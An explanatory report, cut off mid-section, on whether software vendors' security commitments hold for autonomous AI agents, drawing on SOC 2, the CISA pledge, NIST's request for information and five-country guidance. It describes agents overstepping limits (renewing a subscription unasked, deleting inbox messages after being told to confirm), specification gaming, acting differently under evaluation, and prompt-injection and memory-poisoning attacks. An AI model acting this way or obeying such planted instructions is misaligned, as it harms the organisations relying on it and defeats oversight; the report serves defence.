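# Do Enterprise Software Security Commitments Hold for Autonomous AI Agents?

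## What software vendors promise, and what an AI agent is

Most large organisations run on software that they rent by subscription. Their payroll, customer records and email sit on the servers of another company, the vendor, and staff reach them over the internet. This is called software as a service (SaaS). A customer has no practical way to inspect the vendor's servers, so it relies on the vendor's promises to control access, repair flaws, protect data, report breaches, submit to audits and pay for some losses. Such a promise is a security commitment, whether the vendor makes it in a contract, a policy, an audit description or a public pledge.

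Vendors developed these commitments for software that follows steps a programmer wrote in advance. Many of the same companies now sell AI agents, which choose their own steps. An agent might read a company's support inbox, decide which complaints have merit, look up the senders' accounts and issue refunds, without anyone approving each step. Whether the older promises hold for an agent varies by promise, and depends first on what vendors have committed to do.

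### Where vendors make their commitments

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for SOC 2, an audit of a service provider's controls that business customers often ask to see. Its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) defines commitments as declarations management makes to customers about how a system performs. Management can make them in individual agreements, standard contracts, service level agreements or published statements, such as a description of security practices.

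A SaaS contract usually spreads the vendor's commitments over several attachments. The security schedule lists the safeguards that the vendor will maintain, such as encryption and regular penetration tests. The data processing agreement specifies what the vendor may do with personal data, which subcontractors may receive it, and when the vendor must delete it. European law requires such an agreement whenever one company processes personal data on another's behalf. The service level agreement (SLA) sets a measurable performance target, usually for uptime, and gives the customer a credit against its fees if the vendor misses it.

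A SOC 2 report gathers the main commitments in one place. According to AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the fuller version, Type 2, contains the vendor's description of its system, a written assertion by its management, and the outside auditor's opinion with the tests behind it. The auditor judges whether the vendor's controls were suitably designed and worked throughout a set period, well enough to give reasonable assurance that the vendor achieved its "service commitments and system requirements". The vendor chooses those commitments itself, and the auditor judges the controls against AICPA's criteria.

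For example, OneTrust, which sells compliance software, lists six principal commitments in its *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation*, which covers May 2025 to April 2026. It promises to take security measures appropriate to the risk, and to tell customers without undue delay when it becomes aware of a breach. It will keep the service available 99.95% of each calendar month, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. It will guard customers' confidential information as carefully as its own, use it only to provide the service and disclose it only to people who need to know, and destroy it promptly when the service ends. OneTrust supports these commitments with system requirements, which are its internal standards for such things as access reviews, encryption, logging and incident handling.

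Only one of the six commitments contains a number. Most of the others rely on words such as "appropriate" and "promptly", and the first follows the security article of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation almost word for word. Such loose wording is easy to apply to a new kind of product, but it also makes it hard for customers to show that a vendor has fallen short.

The audit is also limited to one OneTrust product. It excludes the hosting company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose controls the auditor assumed were working. To check those controls, a customer needs AWS's own SOC reports, which cover 188 services over the year to March 2026, according to AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026).

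### A public promise: the Secure by Design pledge

A vendor that signs a public pledge makes a promise to everyone and owes it to nobody in particular. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs a prominent one. It began its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023 to move the burden of security from users to software makers without regulating them, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, and it opened the pledge to makers of business software in May 2024. The security firm's summary in Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) gives the seven goals:

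1. Expand multi-factor authentication, which demands a second proof of identity besides the password.
2. Reduce default passwords, the factory settings that are identical on every copy of a product.
3. Reduce whole classes of vulnerability, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field for ordinary text.
4. Get more customers to install security patches.
5. Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, so that outside researchers know how to report a flaw.
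6. Improve the vendor's entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.
7. Provide customers with evidence of intrusions, for instance through logs.

CISA describes its *Secure by Design Pledge* as "voluntary and not legally binding". A signer promises a good-faith effort towards the pledge's goals over the following year, and should publish any measurable progress within that year. If a signer has no measurable progress to report, CISA only encourages it to explain what it tried and what got in the way. CISA had wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives pushed back, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA does not vouch for the results either. Signers give their own accounts in CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, and a notice there disclaims any endorsement of a company or product.

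Those accounts vary widely. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on priority security work for 11 months, but that figure doesn't show what the work achieved. The security company Sophos conceded in July 2025 that it had not fully met every goal. Bright Defense, which cites both, points out that CISA doesn't prescribe a common audit format or scoring, so two signers may measure their progress from different baselines.

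Sixty-eight companies signed the pledge at its launch. CISA later counted more than 250, and by July 2026 its page listed 367, according to Bright Defense. An earlier, undated copy of the list, CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, has 267 names, including Microsoft, AWS and Salesforce. It does not include OpenAI or Anthropic, two leading developers of the models that agents run on, though either may have signed later.

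Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who ran the campaign, left the government in spring 2025, while the list was still growing. CISA's acting director said that the agency stood by the principles but that its approach would "evolve". In November 2026, two and a half years into the voluntary pledge, Lord and Zabierek launched a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute, apparently because they thought the problem was still not under control. *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) argues that the industry's incentives reward speed to market over customer safety, and that software makers should bear responsibility because they are best placed to prevent harm.

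On August 27, 2026, more than 100 organisations published a newer and even looser pledge, the Collective Cyber Defense letter, on the threat of AI-enabled attacks. The number of signers soon passed 200, with Microsoft, Google, AWS and Anthropic among them. The letter contains no deadlines or measurable targets, as Smith (2026) complains in *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*. Smith does find one usable sentence, which asks security companies to measure progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly attacks are contained and whether fixes work. Smith advises buyers to ask the vendor about those measures at the next renewal, such as its median time to contain an attack. This can give a public promise force if the customer gets the answer into the contract.

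### Five kinds of commitment

Software vendors make five kinds of promises that require quite different things of them, such as destroying data or paying a fee credit.

| Kind | What the vendor promises | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Process | What it will do as a matter of routine | Appropriate security measures; destruction of data when the service ends |
| Property | What the product will be like | 99.95% availability; no default passwords |
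| Response | What it will do when trouble comes | Notice of a breach without undue delay |
| Evidence | What it will show the customer | A SOC 2 report; logs that reveal an intrusion |
| Payment | What it will pay | Fee credits for missed uptime; compensation for some losses |

Some promises belong to two kinds. An uptime promise describes the service, but if the vendor misses the target, it becomes a promise about payment. Promises about payment, in the last row, are also the ones vendors advertise least. Neither OneTrust's six principal commitments nor CISA's seven goals include a promise to pay.

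A vendor can follow a process, such as training its staff and reviewing its code, whatever it sells. But promising a property of the product, such as how it will behave, is harder when the product chooses its own actions.

Whether a commitment binds the vendor depends mostly on where the vendor made it. A customer can enforce commitments in the contract, including the security schedule, the data processing agreement and the SLA, though contracts commonly cap how much the customer can recover. Some duties also bind by statute, such as those under European rules on securing personal data. A SOC 2 report creates no new promise to the customer. OneTrust's commitments, for example, bind it because they also appear in its contracts, terms of service and SLAs, and its auditor accepts no duty to readers outside a defined group of customers, partners and others who know the system. A security policy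 on a vendor's website binds the vendor if the contract incorporates it. Even a purely public claim carries some legal risk if it turns out to be inaccurate, as Bright Defense notes of the CISA pledge.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to decide which actions to take towards a goal and takes them through tools. The model is usually a large language model, a program that by itself can only take in text and produce more text. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools, memory and execution environment. A tool is a function that the harness can run when the model's output calls for it, such as a database search or an email program. Memory is text that the harness keeps from one session to the next. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that authorise the harness to act in other systems.

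Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to find the customers whose contracts end next month and email each of them a renewal offer. The harness combines this request with the vendor's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and any relevant notes from memory, and sends it all to the model as one long text. The model replies with a short passage in an agreed format, which names a tool (here the customer database) and the search to run. The harness reads the passage, attaches the credential and runs the search. It then adds the results, say forty names, to the text and sends everything back to the model.

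The model may then choose to read recent emails with each customer before it writes, a step that the manager didn't mention and no programmer specified. It requests the emails, and the harness fetches them and adds them to the text. The model drafts forty offers and requests the email tool for each one. When it judges the job complete, it writes a closing message to the manager, and the harness saves whatever may be useful next time.

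The model in this example has no direct access to the database. It can only output requests, which the harness, which is ordinary code, can reject. But in many systems, a credential that can look up the contracts ending next month can also look up all the others, and a harness that checks only the credential will run either search.

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, such as an email or web page, so that the agent follows them. For example, one of the forty customers' emails might contain white text on a white background telling the reader to forward the entire customer list to an outside address, and the model might then request that action.

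The agent itself sends the list, using a valid credential and a tool it has permission to use, so the attacker never logs in. Vendors can make such attacks less likely to succeed, but they have no patch that removes the weakness, because the model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of text.

### When a commitment transfers

A vendor can add an agent to its product, keep a promise to the letter, and still leave the customer less safe than before, so it is not enough to check that the old wording fits the new product. In this report, a commitment transfers to agents if it meets all three of these conditions: its words still apply, the vendor can still keep it, and keeping it still protects the customer as before. This is a working definition and does not come from a statute or standard.

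Encryption of stored data is an easy first case. Vendors commonly promise to encrypt customer data on their disks and backups, so that someone who steals a disk without the key can't read it. This promise still applies when the customer uses an AI agent. An agent creates new kinds of stored data, such as its memory and the transcripts of its past sessions, but these are files and database entries like any others, so a promise about customer data covers them. The vendor can still keep the promise, because encryption happens in the storage system and works the same way whatever program asks for the data.

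Encryption on disk meets the third condition, so the commitment transfers. It still gives customers the same protection against the theft of disks and backups. It does not stop an agent manipulated by a prompt injection, because the storage system decrypts data for any program with a valid credential, but it never stopped a dishonest employee with a valid login either.

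## Whether agents differ in kind from other software

Unlike encryption on disk, many commitments concern what the product itself does, and these may lose their basis when the product is an agent. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Conventional software follows paths that its developers fixed in advance.
2. Security commitments rely on those fixed paths.
3. Agents choose their own paths.
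4. So the commitments lose their basis when the product is an agent.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend most of this in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, written on behalf of Perplexity, whose agents serve thousands of businesses. They write that developers mostly specify the workflows of conventional software explicitly, whereas an agent accepts a broad goal and constructs the workflow as it goes. Many security mechanisms assume conventional software and are "not always well suited" to agents.

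Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) contrast agents with traditional programs in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In their account, a developer can see where a traditional program's behaviour changes and test it exhaustively, while an agent's behaviour emerges from billions of numbers the model learned in training. An organisation that uses an agent must therefore trust the agent's judgment as well as its execution.

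### Testing the premises

The premise about conventional software is only roughly true. Nobody tests an ordinary program exhaustively, because even one that adds two 64-bit numbers has more than 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs. Attackers have long made programs do things their authors never intended, for instance through SQL injection. Programs can also interact in harmful ways without an attacker. In the Flash Crash of 2010, which Hayum and colleagues cite, the US stock market lost nearly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, partly because of high-frequency trading algorithms.

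Despite these objections, agents still differ from other software in a narrower way. When ordinary software misbehaves, an engineer can usually find the lines of code responsible, change them and test that the fault is gone. A model has no such lines to change, and although its developer can retrain it, they will struggle to confirm that the weakness is gone in every context.

Some security commitments rely on fixed paths more than others. Promises about process hardly rely on them, but a vendor must be able to predict or restrict what its product does before it can safely promise that the product will never send customer records to a stranger.

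Security teams also have long experience with employees, who make their own choices when they use software. Li and colleagues explain that desktop systems give people broad access on the assumption that most users act in good faith, that audits and real-world consequences deter many of the others, and that people work fairly slowly. Some of these assumptions fail for an agent, which works much faster and cannot be fired or jailed.

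The premise that agents choose their own paths is truer of some agents than others. Some settle their steps before they read any outside content, so a malicious email can't add a new step, though it may still corrupt the data that passes between steps. The harness of the sales agent described earlier could allow only one database search, followed by emails to the addresses it returned, which would leave the agent little to choose except its wording.

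Much of an agent is ordinary software with ordinary flaws. Li and colleagues describe a flaw in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. The attack did not depend on the model's decisions, and a vendor can patch such a flaw in the usual way.

The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one it is meant to prove. Promises about how the product will behave become harder to keep as the agent gets more freedom to choose its own steps, but promises about the vendor's own conduct may hardly change. A tightly scripted agent can be more like conventional software than like another product labeled an "agent".

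### Six properties that strain promises

The first property is autonomy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which agencies of five countries wrote together in May 2026, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require reboots. The agent would help the vendor meet a promise of 99.95% availability while leaving known vulnerabilities unpatched. This is specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal goal but defeats its purpose. It makes promises about the product's properties harder to keep, since an agent may pursue one promised property at the expense of another.

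Agents also mix instructions with data, so text hidden in an email can redirect them. Other software has had versions of this problem for decades, and programmers have good remedies for some of them. For instance, they can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text is never run as a command. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data. A vendor that promises to disclose confidential information only to people who need it may therefore break that promise even if its login system works correctly.

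An attacker can also give the instruction openly. In one of the five-country scenarios, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks whether the insider may request it. A promise to provide customers with evidence of intrusions means little if the agent can erase that evidence on request.

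A third difficulty is that the same input can produce different output. A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and the software around it often picks among the likely ones partly at random. Small differences in the surrounding text or in the state of other systems can also change the result. This weakens promises about evidence. An auditor who sees an ordinary control work twenty times can reasonably expect it to work again under the same conditions, but an agent that makes twenty good decisions may still make a bad one under those conditions.

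Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, argues that unreliable behaviour is a security vulnerability even when nobody is attacking. The centre says critical infrastructure needs reliability between 99.9% and 99.999%, in a filing reviewed by Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. Even at 99.9%, an agent that handles 10,000 refunds a month would get ten wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for small refunds but would be alarming for firewall changes.

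An agent's memory can make a mistake or an attack last beyond the session in which it began. Suppose an email in March leads an agent to record an attacker's bank account as a supplier's. In June the agent pays the supplier's invoice into that account, even if the original email has been deleted. Hayum and colleagues warn that any storage an agent can write to and later read may preserve a compromise indefinitely. This makes incident response commitments harder to keep, because a vendor that has contained an incident must also find out what it left in the agent's memory.

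An agent that adapts is also harder to certify. Its behaviour can change as its memory fills up, even if the vendor doesn't release a new version, so an audit of the past year may describe a system that now acts differently. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation, which would make a good test result weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

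Other software has long depended on chains of third-party tools, but an agent can choose among its tools while it works. It chooses partly based on descriptions that the tools' makers wrote, and it picks tools with persuasive descriptions more often. In another of the five-country scenarios, an organisation connects an outside scheduling component to a customer support agent without properly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker takes over the component, uses permissions that the agent checked only at start-up, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

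Such chains make process promises harder to keep, because a vendor can't easily vet every supplier in advance if the agent selects some of them while it is running. They also complicate promises to pay, because compensation often depends on whose fault the loss was, and the agencies warn that fragmented logs and a string of separate decisions can make it hard to tell which component caused an error.

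The links in a chain may themselves be agents. Hayum and colleagues cite an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which an attack planted in one agent's memory spread through a network of a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds of paired conversations. They add that real deployments are less uniform, so the figure shows how such an attack could spread but doesn't predict how fast.

Speed is the last of the six, and it mainly affects promises about response. Notice "without undue delay" helps a customer who can still act when it arrives. A vendor that detects a problem and notifies the customer within an hour has done well by ordinary standards, but an agent that makes one tool call a second will make 3,600 in that hour. Some of those calls, such as a transfer of funds or an email to an outsider, may be irreversible.

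### The case for extending existing practice

The opposing view starts from the fact that agents are software. They run on servers, communicate over networks and log in with credentials, so they face most of the same threats as other software. The Cybersecurity Coalition, which represents companies that use and secure agents, calls agentic AI an evolution of AI rather than a new paradigm, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The Coalition wants standards bodies to build on their existing work and concentrate on what is unique about agents.

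Several established principles carry over easily to agents. Least privilege, for example, means that each user or program gets only the access it needs. The principle applies however a program makes decisions, though the decision method affects how hard it is to work out what access the program needs. Separate rules for agents would also create practical problems, because most products will mix agents with conventional software, and vendors would have to decide which rules applied to each part. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warns that overlapping laws could conflict and argues that new laws should address only demonstrated gaps.

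In practice, extension often means an overlay, which selects security controls from a catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes one such catalogue, SP 800-53, and proposed overlays of it for AI in August 2025. In the concept paper for that proposal, quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), NIST acknowledges that AI brings risks "distinct from traditional software" but presents the existing controls as a foundation that organisations can adapt.

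Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page last updated on October 20, 2026, still lists the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals. (The title follows a September 2026 executive order that requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) The only overlay with a published outline is for predictive AI, which a bank might use to forecast defaults. A vendor that promises today to follow SP 800-53 is therefore promising controls that NIST has not yet adapted to agents.

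NIST has moved faster elsewhere, again by building on older documents. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) drew explicitly on NIST's existing frameworks and named new considerations arising from agents' ability to act and their skill at hacking. On November 2, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed updating NIST's general incident response guidelines as a future task. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning with a new focus on agents, and invited comments until December 18.

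### What NIST asked and what it heard

NIST put the matter to industry and researchers on January 8, 2026. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covered systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots. NIST set aside the flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak login mechanisms. It concentrated on three risks from the models inside agents:

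- attacks through data, such as prompt injection or the corruption of training data
- backdoors that someone has deliberately placed in a model
- harm from a model that nobody has attacked, for instance through specification gaming

NIST asked about threats, security practices, assessment methods, ways to limit and monitor an agent's surroundings, and priorities for research and government. One question was whether there were ways in which existing best practices "may not be appropriate" for agents.

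More than 80 substantive comments arrived in March. The filers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce, many security companies, trade associations, think tanks, university researchers and California's privacy regulator. Companies that sell agents or security for them far outnumbered those that mainly buy them, though JPMorgan Chase and the banking associations also filed.

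In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5), NIST's own account of the comments, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents present novel security threats and that concern about security holds back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that fundamental cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adaptation. They wanted implementation guidance, help with sharing information, and standards from the government.

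Wallsten and Oh Lam, who reviewed the filings for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, found much the same. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. Yet the filers also treated agents as categorically different from both traditional software and chatbots, usually because agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and many steps at machine speed. Many named indirect prompt injection as the leading threat, and several argued that ordinary code outside the model must be able to block an agent's actions.

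The agreement that agents pose new threats is weaker evidence than it looks, because NIST had asked respondents for threats that were "unique" to agents and distinct from those of traditional software. Both reviews also report opinions, not measurements of how often agents fail.

Many of the same organisations held both that agents are different and that they need no new regime. These positions are compatible, because the first is about how systems fail and the second is about which documents should contain the rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that conventional controls can govern an agent's environment and tools, but that the model and the harness present risks that traditional methods were not designed to address. An existing framework can therefore keep its older controls for the environment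 and tools and add new ones for the model and harness.

The history of computing platforms in Li and colleagues suggests that smartphones are a precedent for agents. Phones run apps from developers their owners have never heard of, and earlier desktop security was not built for that. Apple and Google responded by confining each app to a sandbox and using permissions to control what it could reach. They applied the old principle of limiting access through mechanisms adapted to a new kind of platform.

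Those who stress the difference also want to keep some existing protections. Mackoul (2026), in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, writes for a group of computing researchers that securing agents is in many ways "fundamentally different" from past challenges. Li and colleagues ask for new ways to describe and control what an agent may do, but they would keep isolation and adapt least privilege. The disagreement is over how much of the needed protection already exists. Anthropic and Microsoft, for example, both told NIST that current incident guidelines do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm.

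Commercial interest probably explains some of the support for extension. Trade associations asked for voluntary, flexible guidance, which costs their members less than binding rules. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research centre that doesn't sell agents, also favoured extension.

Voluntary standards can still affect what companies are required to do. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to include it in their own requirements. This could clarify what a promise of "appropriate" security measures requires, which is hard to enforce while nobody has settled what is appropriate for an agent. It would help less where a customer's contract names a specific older standard.

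### The guidance from five countries

The May 2026 guidance is the most direct official advice to organisations considering agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US agencies CISA and the National Security Agency, and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and includes recommendations for developers, vendors and the organisations that operate agents.

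In the dispute over frameworks, the agencies want organisations to manage AI security within the ones they already use, and they describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems". Most of the controls they recommend are familiar, such as limited privileges, separate identities, isolation and continuous monitoring. But they concede that rules made for human actors don't always work for autonomous agents, and that the relevant standards are immature.

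They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Organisations should start small and expand gradually. A human should approve any high-impact action, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Organisations should also consider whether they could use simpler automation or drop the task altogether. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, they should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and put the ability to contain and reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency.

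This caution is consistent with using existing frameworks, because an organisation can manage a risk it can't yet control by avoiding it. The agencies have in effect chosen to do that for sensitive tasks, but they support the choice with hypothetical scenarios and general reasoning, and give no failure rates. Security agencies also have more reason to worry about a serious breach than about missed savings. A business with a well-confined agent might reasonably accept more risk than the agencies advise.

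The advice makes no exception for customers whose vendors have signed strong security commitments or passed an audit. The agencies evidently don't think, at least for now, that a customer can rely on either to make an agent safe for work such as handling payroll or medical records.

One reason is that vendors may lack evidence for their promises. The agencies warn that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. A vendor may therefore sincerely promise that its agent will resist manipulation without being able to verify it, and its auditor may be unable to verify it either. A promise to pay would still have some value after a loss, but it would not restore the privacy of leaked records.

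CISA, which contributed to the guidance, launched its Secure by Design campaign to move the burden of security from customers to software makers. Under the guidance, developers should build agents with limited privileges and safe defaults. But customers who follow it must still choose the agent's tasks, restrict its access, monitor it and arrange for human approval, which leaves much of the burden with them.

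Vendors already sell agents for work that falls outside the advice. The refund agent from the start of this report reads customers' account details and pays out money, so it is hard to call its task non-sensitive. A company that buys it anyway should give more weight to the vendor's promises about what the agent cannot do than to promises about how well it will behave. If courts treat published advice as a measure of reasonable care, the vendor could also use that advice against the company after a loss, arguing that the company should never have given an agent that job.

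## Promises about access and permission

An agent's credentials are the first limit on what it can do, and vendors have long made promises about the access credentials give. They usually promise that only authenticated and authorised users can reach a function, and that those users' access follows the principle of least privilege. Authentication establishes who the user is, and authorisation determines what they may do.

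Companies mostly apply least privilege by role. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each role only the access it requires, as one of the conventional precautions to take before adopting agents. An accounts clerk, for example, can use the payment system but not the personnel files. The clerk can also pay any approved supplier, even on a day when the work involves only three. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), companies accepted this compromise because they couldn't feasibly redraw a person's permissions for every task.

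The promise therefore treats permission to reach a system as permission to do whatever the system allows. OAuth, the standard that many web services use to let one program act for a user, works this way. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that under OAuth a bank can check whether an agent may make transfers, but it never learns that the user meant one transfer of $100 to Bob.

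With employees, good faith and fear of consequences help fill this gap. Shajari (2026) argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that companies can build some of the restraints on employees into software, such as a rule that two people must approve a payment, but that others, such as professional responsibility, have no straightforward equivalent in an agent.

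### The invoice agent

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, describes a case where every access check succeeds and the result is still wrong. An agent that processes a company's invoices finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would hold up the invoices, so it tries to renew the subscription. The company may well allow payments of this amount to this supplier.

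| Step | Employee | Conventional program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved invoice arrives | Compares it with the purchase order and submits it | Matches it against fixed rules and pays it | Interprets the invoice and related emails, then chooses a tool to pay it |
| Some information is missing or odd | Decides whether to proceed or ask | Stops if the input breaks a rule | May adapt and carry on |
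| The subscription is about to lapse | Recognises a new commitment and asks a manager | Stops, because renewals fall outside its rules | May infer that renewal helps with the invoices, and try to pay |
| What prevents an unauthorised renewal | A policy on who approves what | The program's own rules | Only limits that someone has added for the task |

An agent has a valid credential and permission to use the payment function, and it uses them to renew a subscription. Renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. The vendor's promise that only authorised users can reach the payment function still applies, and the vendor has kept it. But the promise no longer protects the customer as it did before, so it does not transfer to agents.

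The conventional program may have held an equally broad credential, but it was safe because its code had no way to trigger a renewal. A company that replaces the program with an agent and reuses the credential removes that limit, even though the permissions stay the same.

The employee in OpenAI's example is careful, and many real employees would renew a cheap subscription without asking. But their employer can question them afterwards, and they are unlikely to make hundreds of such renewals in an afternoon.

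### The confused deputy

Nobody attacked the invoice agent, but an attacker can exploit the same gap. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the classic account, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to files in its own directory because it kept statistics there on which language features customers used. The billing file was in the same directory, so the compiler could write to that too. Customers had no permission to write to the billing file, but they could name a file in which the compiler would save its debugging notes.

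A set of University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, describes the simple attack this allowed. The user tells the compiler to write the notes to the billing file. The operating system confirms that the compiler may write to that file and lets it overwrite the bills. The compiler has authority from both the user and the system, but the check doesn't establish which authority justifies the request. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own authority.

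The guidance from five countries illustrates the idea with a procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to send carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which the attacker could not have done directly.

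The audit trail looks legitimate because it accurately records that the procurement agent used its own valid identity to approve a payment it had permission to approve. A reviewer who looks for unknown users or failed logins will find none. To catch the fraud, the reviewer would need to know who asked for the payment and as part of which task, but ordinary access logs often lack both. The organisation may therefore take much longer to notice the fraud than it would a break-in.

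### Authority for one task at a time

The proposed replacement is task-scoped authority, which gives an agent permission only for what its current task requires. OpenAI and the five countries' agencies describe similar arrangements. Most of the parts are familiar, but they have to work together.

The agent needs its own identity. If it borrows the clerk's login, the company can't tell from the logs which of them acted, and it can't suspend the agent without also locking out the clerk. The agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry, and that systems refuse any unregistered agent.

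When the clerk asks the agent to process this week's invoices, a trusted service creates a task token, a digital record of who made the request, which agent is acting and what the task permits. The harness exchanges the token for short-lived credentials that each allow one action on one resource, such as reading purchase orders. OpenAI advises keeping longer-lived credentials out of the text the model reads. An attacker who manipulates the model then can't make it repeat them.

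The systems that the agent uses must then check each action against the task. Checking only at start-up is not enough, since the procurement agent would have passed, and neither is checking each request by itself. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) observes that existing authorisation software generally evaluates one request from one caller and keeps no history. Such software may let an agent read a confidential file and later email an outsider, although the two actions together amount to a leak. When one agent passes work to another, Tallam would give the second agent only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds, so delegation can never add authority.

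Consequential actions also need approval from someone other than the agent. The subscription renewal would need approval from a person authorized to sign contracts for the company. *HGC* (Majid, 2026), a design for keeping control when a company switches agent providers, ties each approval to the exact action. For example, if a manager approves an order from one supplier, for one amount, to one address, the approval lapses if the agent then changes the address.

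Approval works differently across existing products. According to Majid's comparison, OpenAI's Codex can ask for approval of a single command or of a whole category for the rest of a session. Amazon's AgentCore checks each tool call against a policy instead of asking a person for consent, and it has a setting that logs violations without blocking them. A promise that an agent "requires approval" therefore means little until the vendor specifies what one approval covers. Approval also comes too late to prevent some harms. In another of OpenAI's examples, a person approves each reply that an agent drafts to a customer, but the agent has already read the customer's sensitive records.

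Finally, the company must be able to withdraw an agent's authority, including over work the agent has passed on. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent may leave valid tokens with other services, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Shajari describes a similar problem in which a trading agent's order is authorised and queued before the agent's trading limit falls. A program that treats the authorisation as final will still submit the order. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority, stamping the number on the order, and rejecting the order just before submission if the number is out of date.

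In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) tested whether task-scoped credentials prevent harm when an agent attempts actions outside its task. Five small models worked through 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments, each with a malicious instruction hidden in the material. Hagverdiyev recorded each model's next request and sent it unchanged to a service under a broad credential and under task-scoped ones. The models chose an action outside their task in about a third of the 6,374 valid decisions. The service carried out a harmful action in 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions under the broad credential, depending on the model, and in none under the task-scoped credentials.

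Hagverdiyev wrote the task limits by hand and counted only actions outside them as harmful, so a service that enforced the limits correctly was bound to score zero. The more useful findings are that most of the models' bad choices took effect under the broad credential, and that the limits never blocked a permitted request. The experiment doesn't show what happens when an attack stays within the task, such as by changing the bank details on an invoice the agent is supposed to pay.

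### Enforcement outside the model

Telling the model about these limits does not enforce them. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. Enforcement outside the model uses ordinary code to block forbidden actions, whatever the model decides.

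*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system called FORGE. It attaches to the points where the agent's software calls the model or a tool, and records each message, tool call and result as a node in a graph. Links connect each node to the earlier events that may have influenced it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document. The document contains a hidden instruction to send out internal data. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to email an outside address. FORGE pauses the email and collects the relevant facts: what the action is, who is behind it and which events led to it. It then tests those facts against rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. The rule for this case is one line:

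`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

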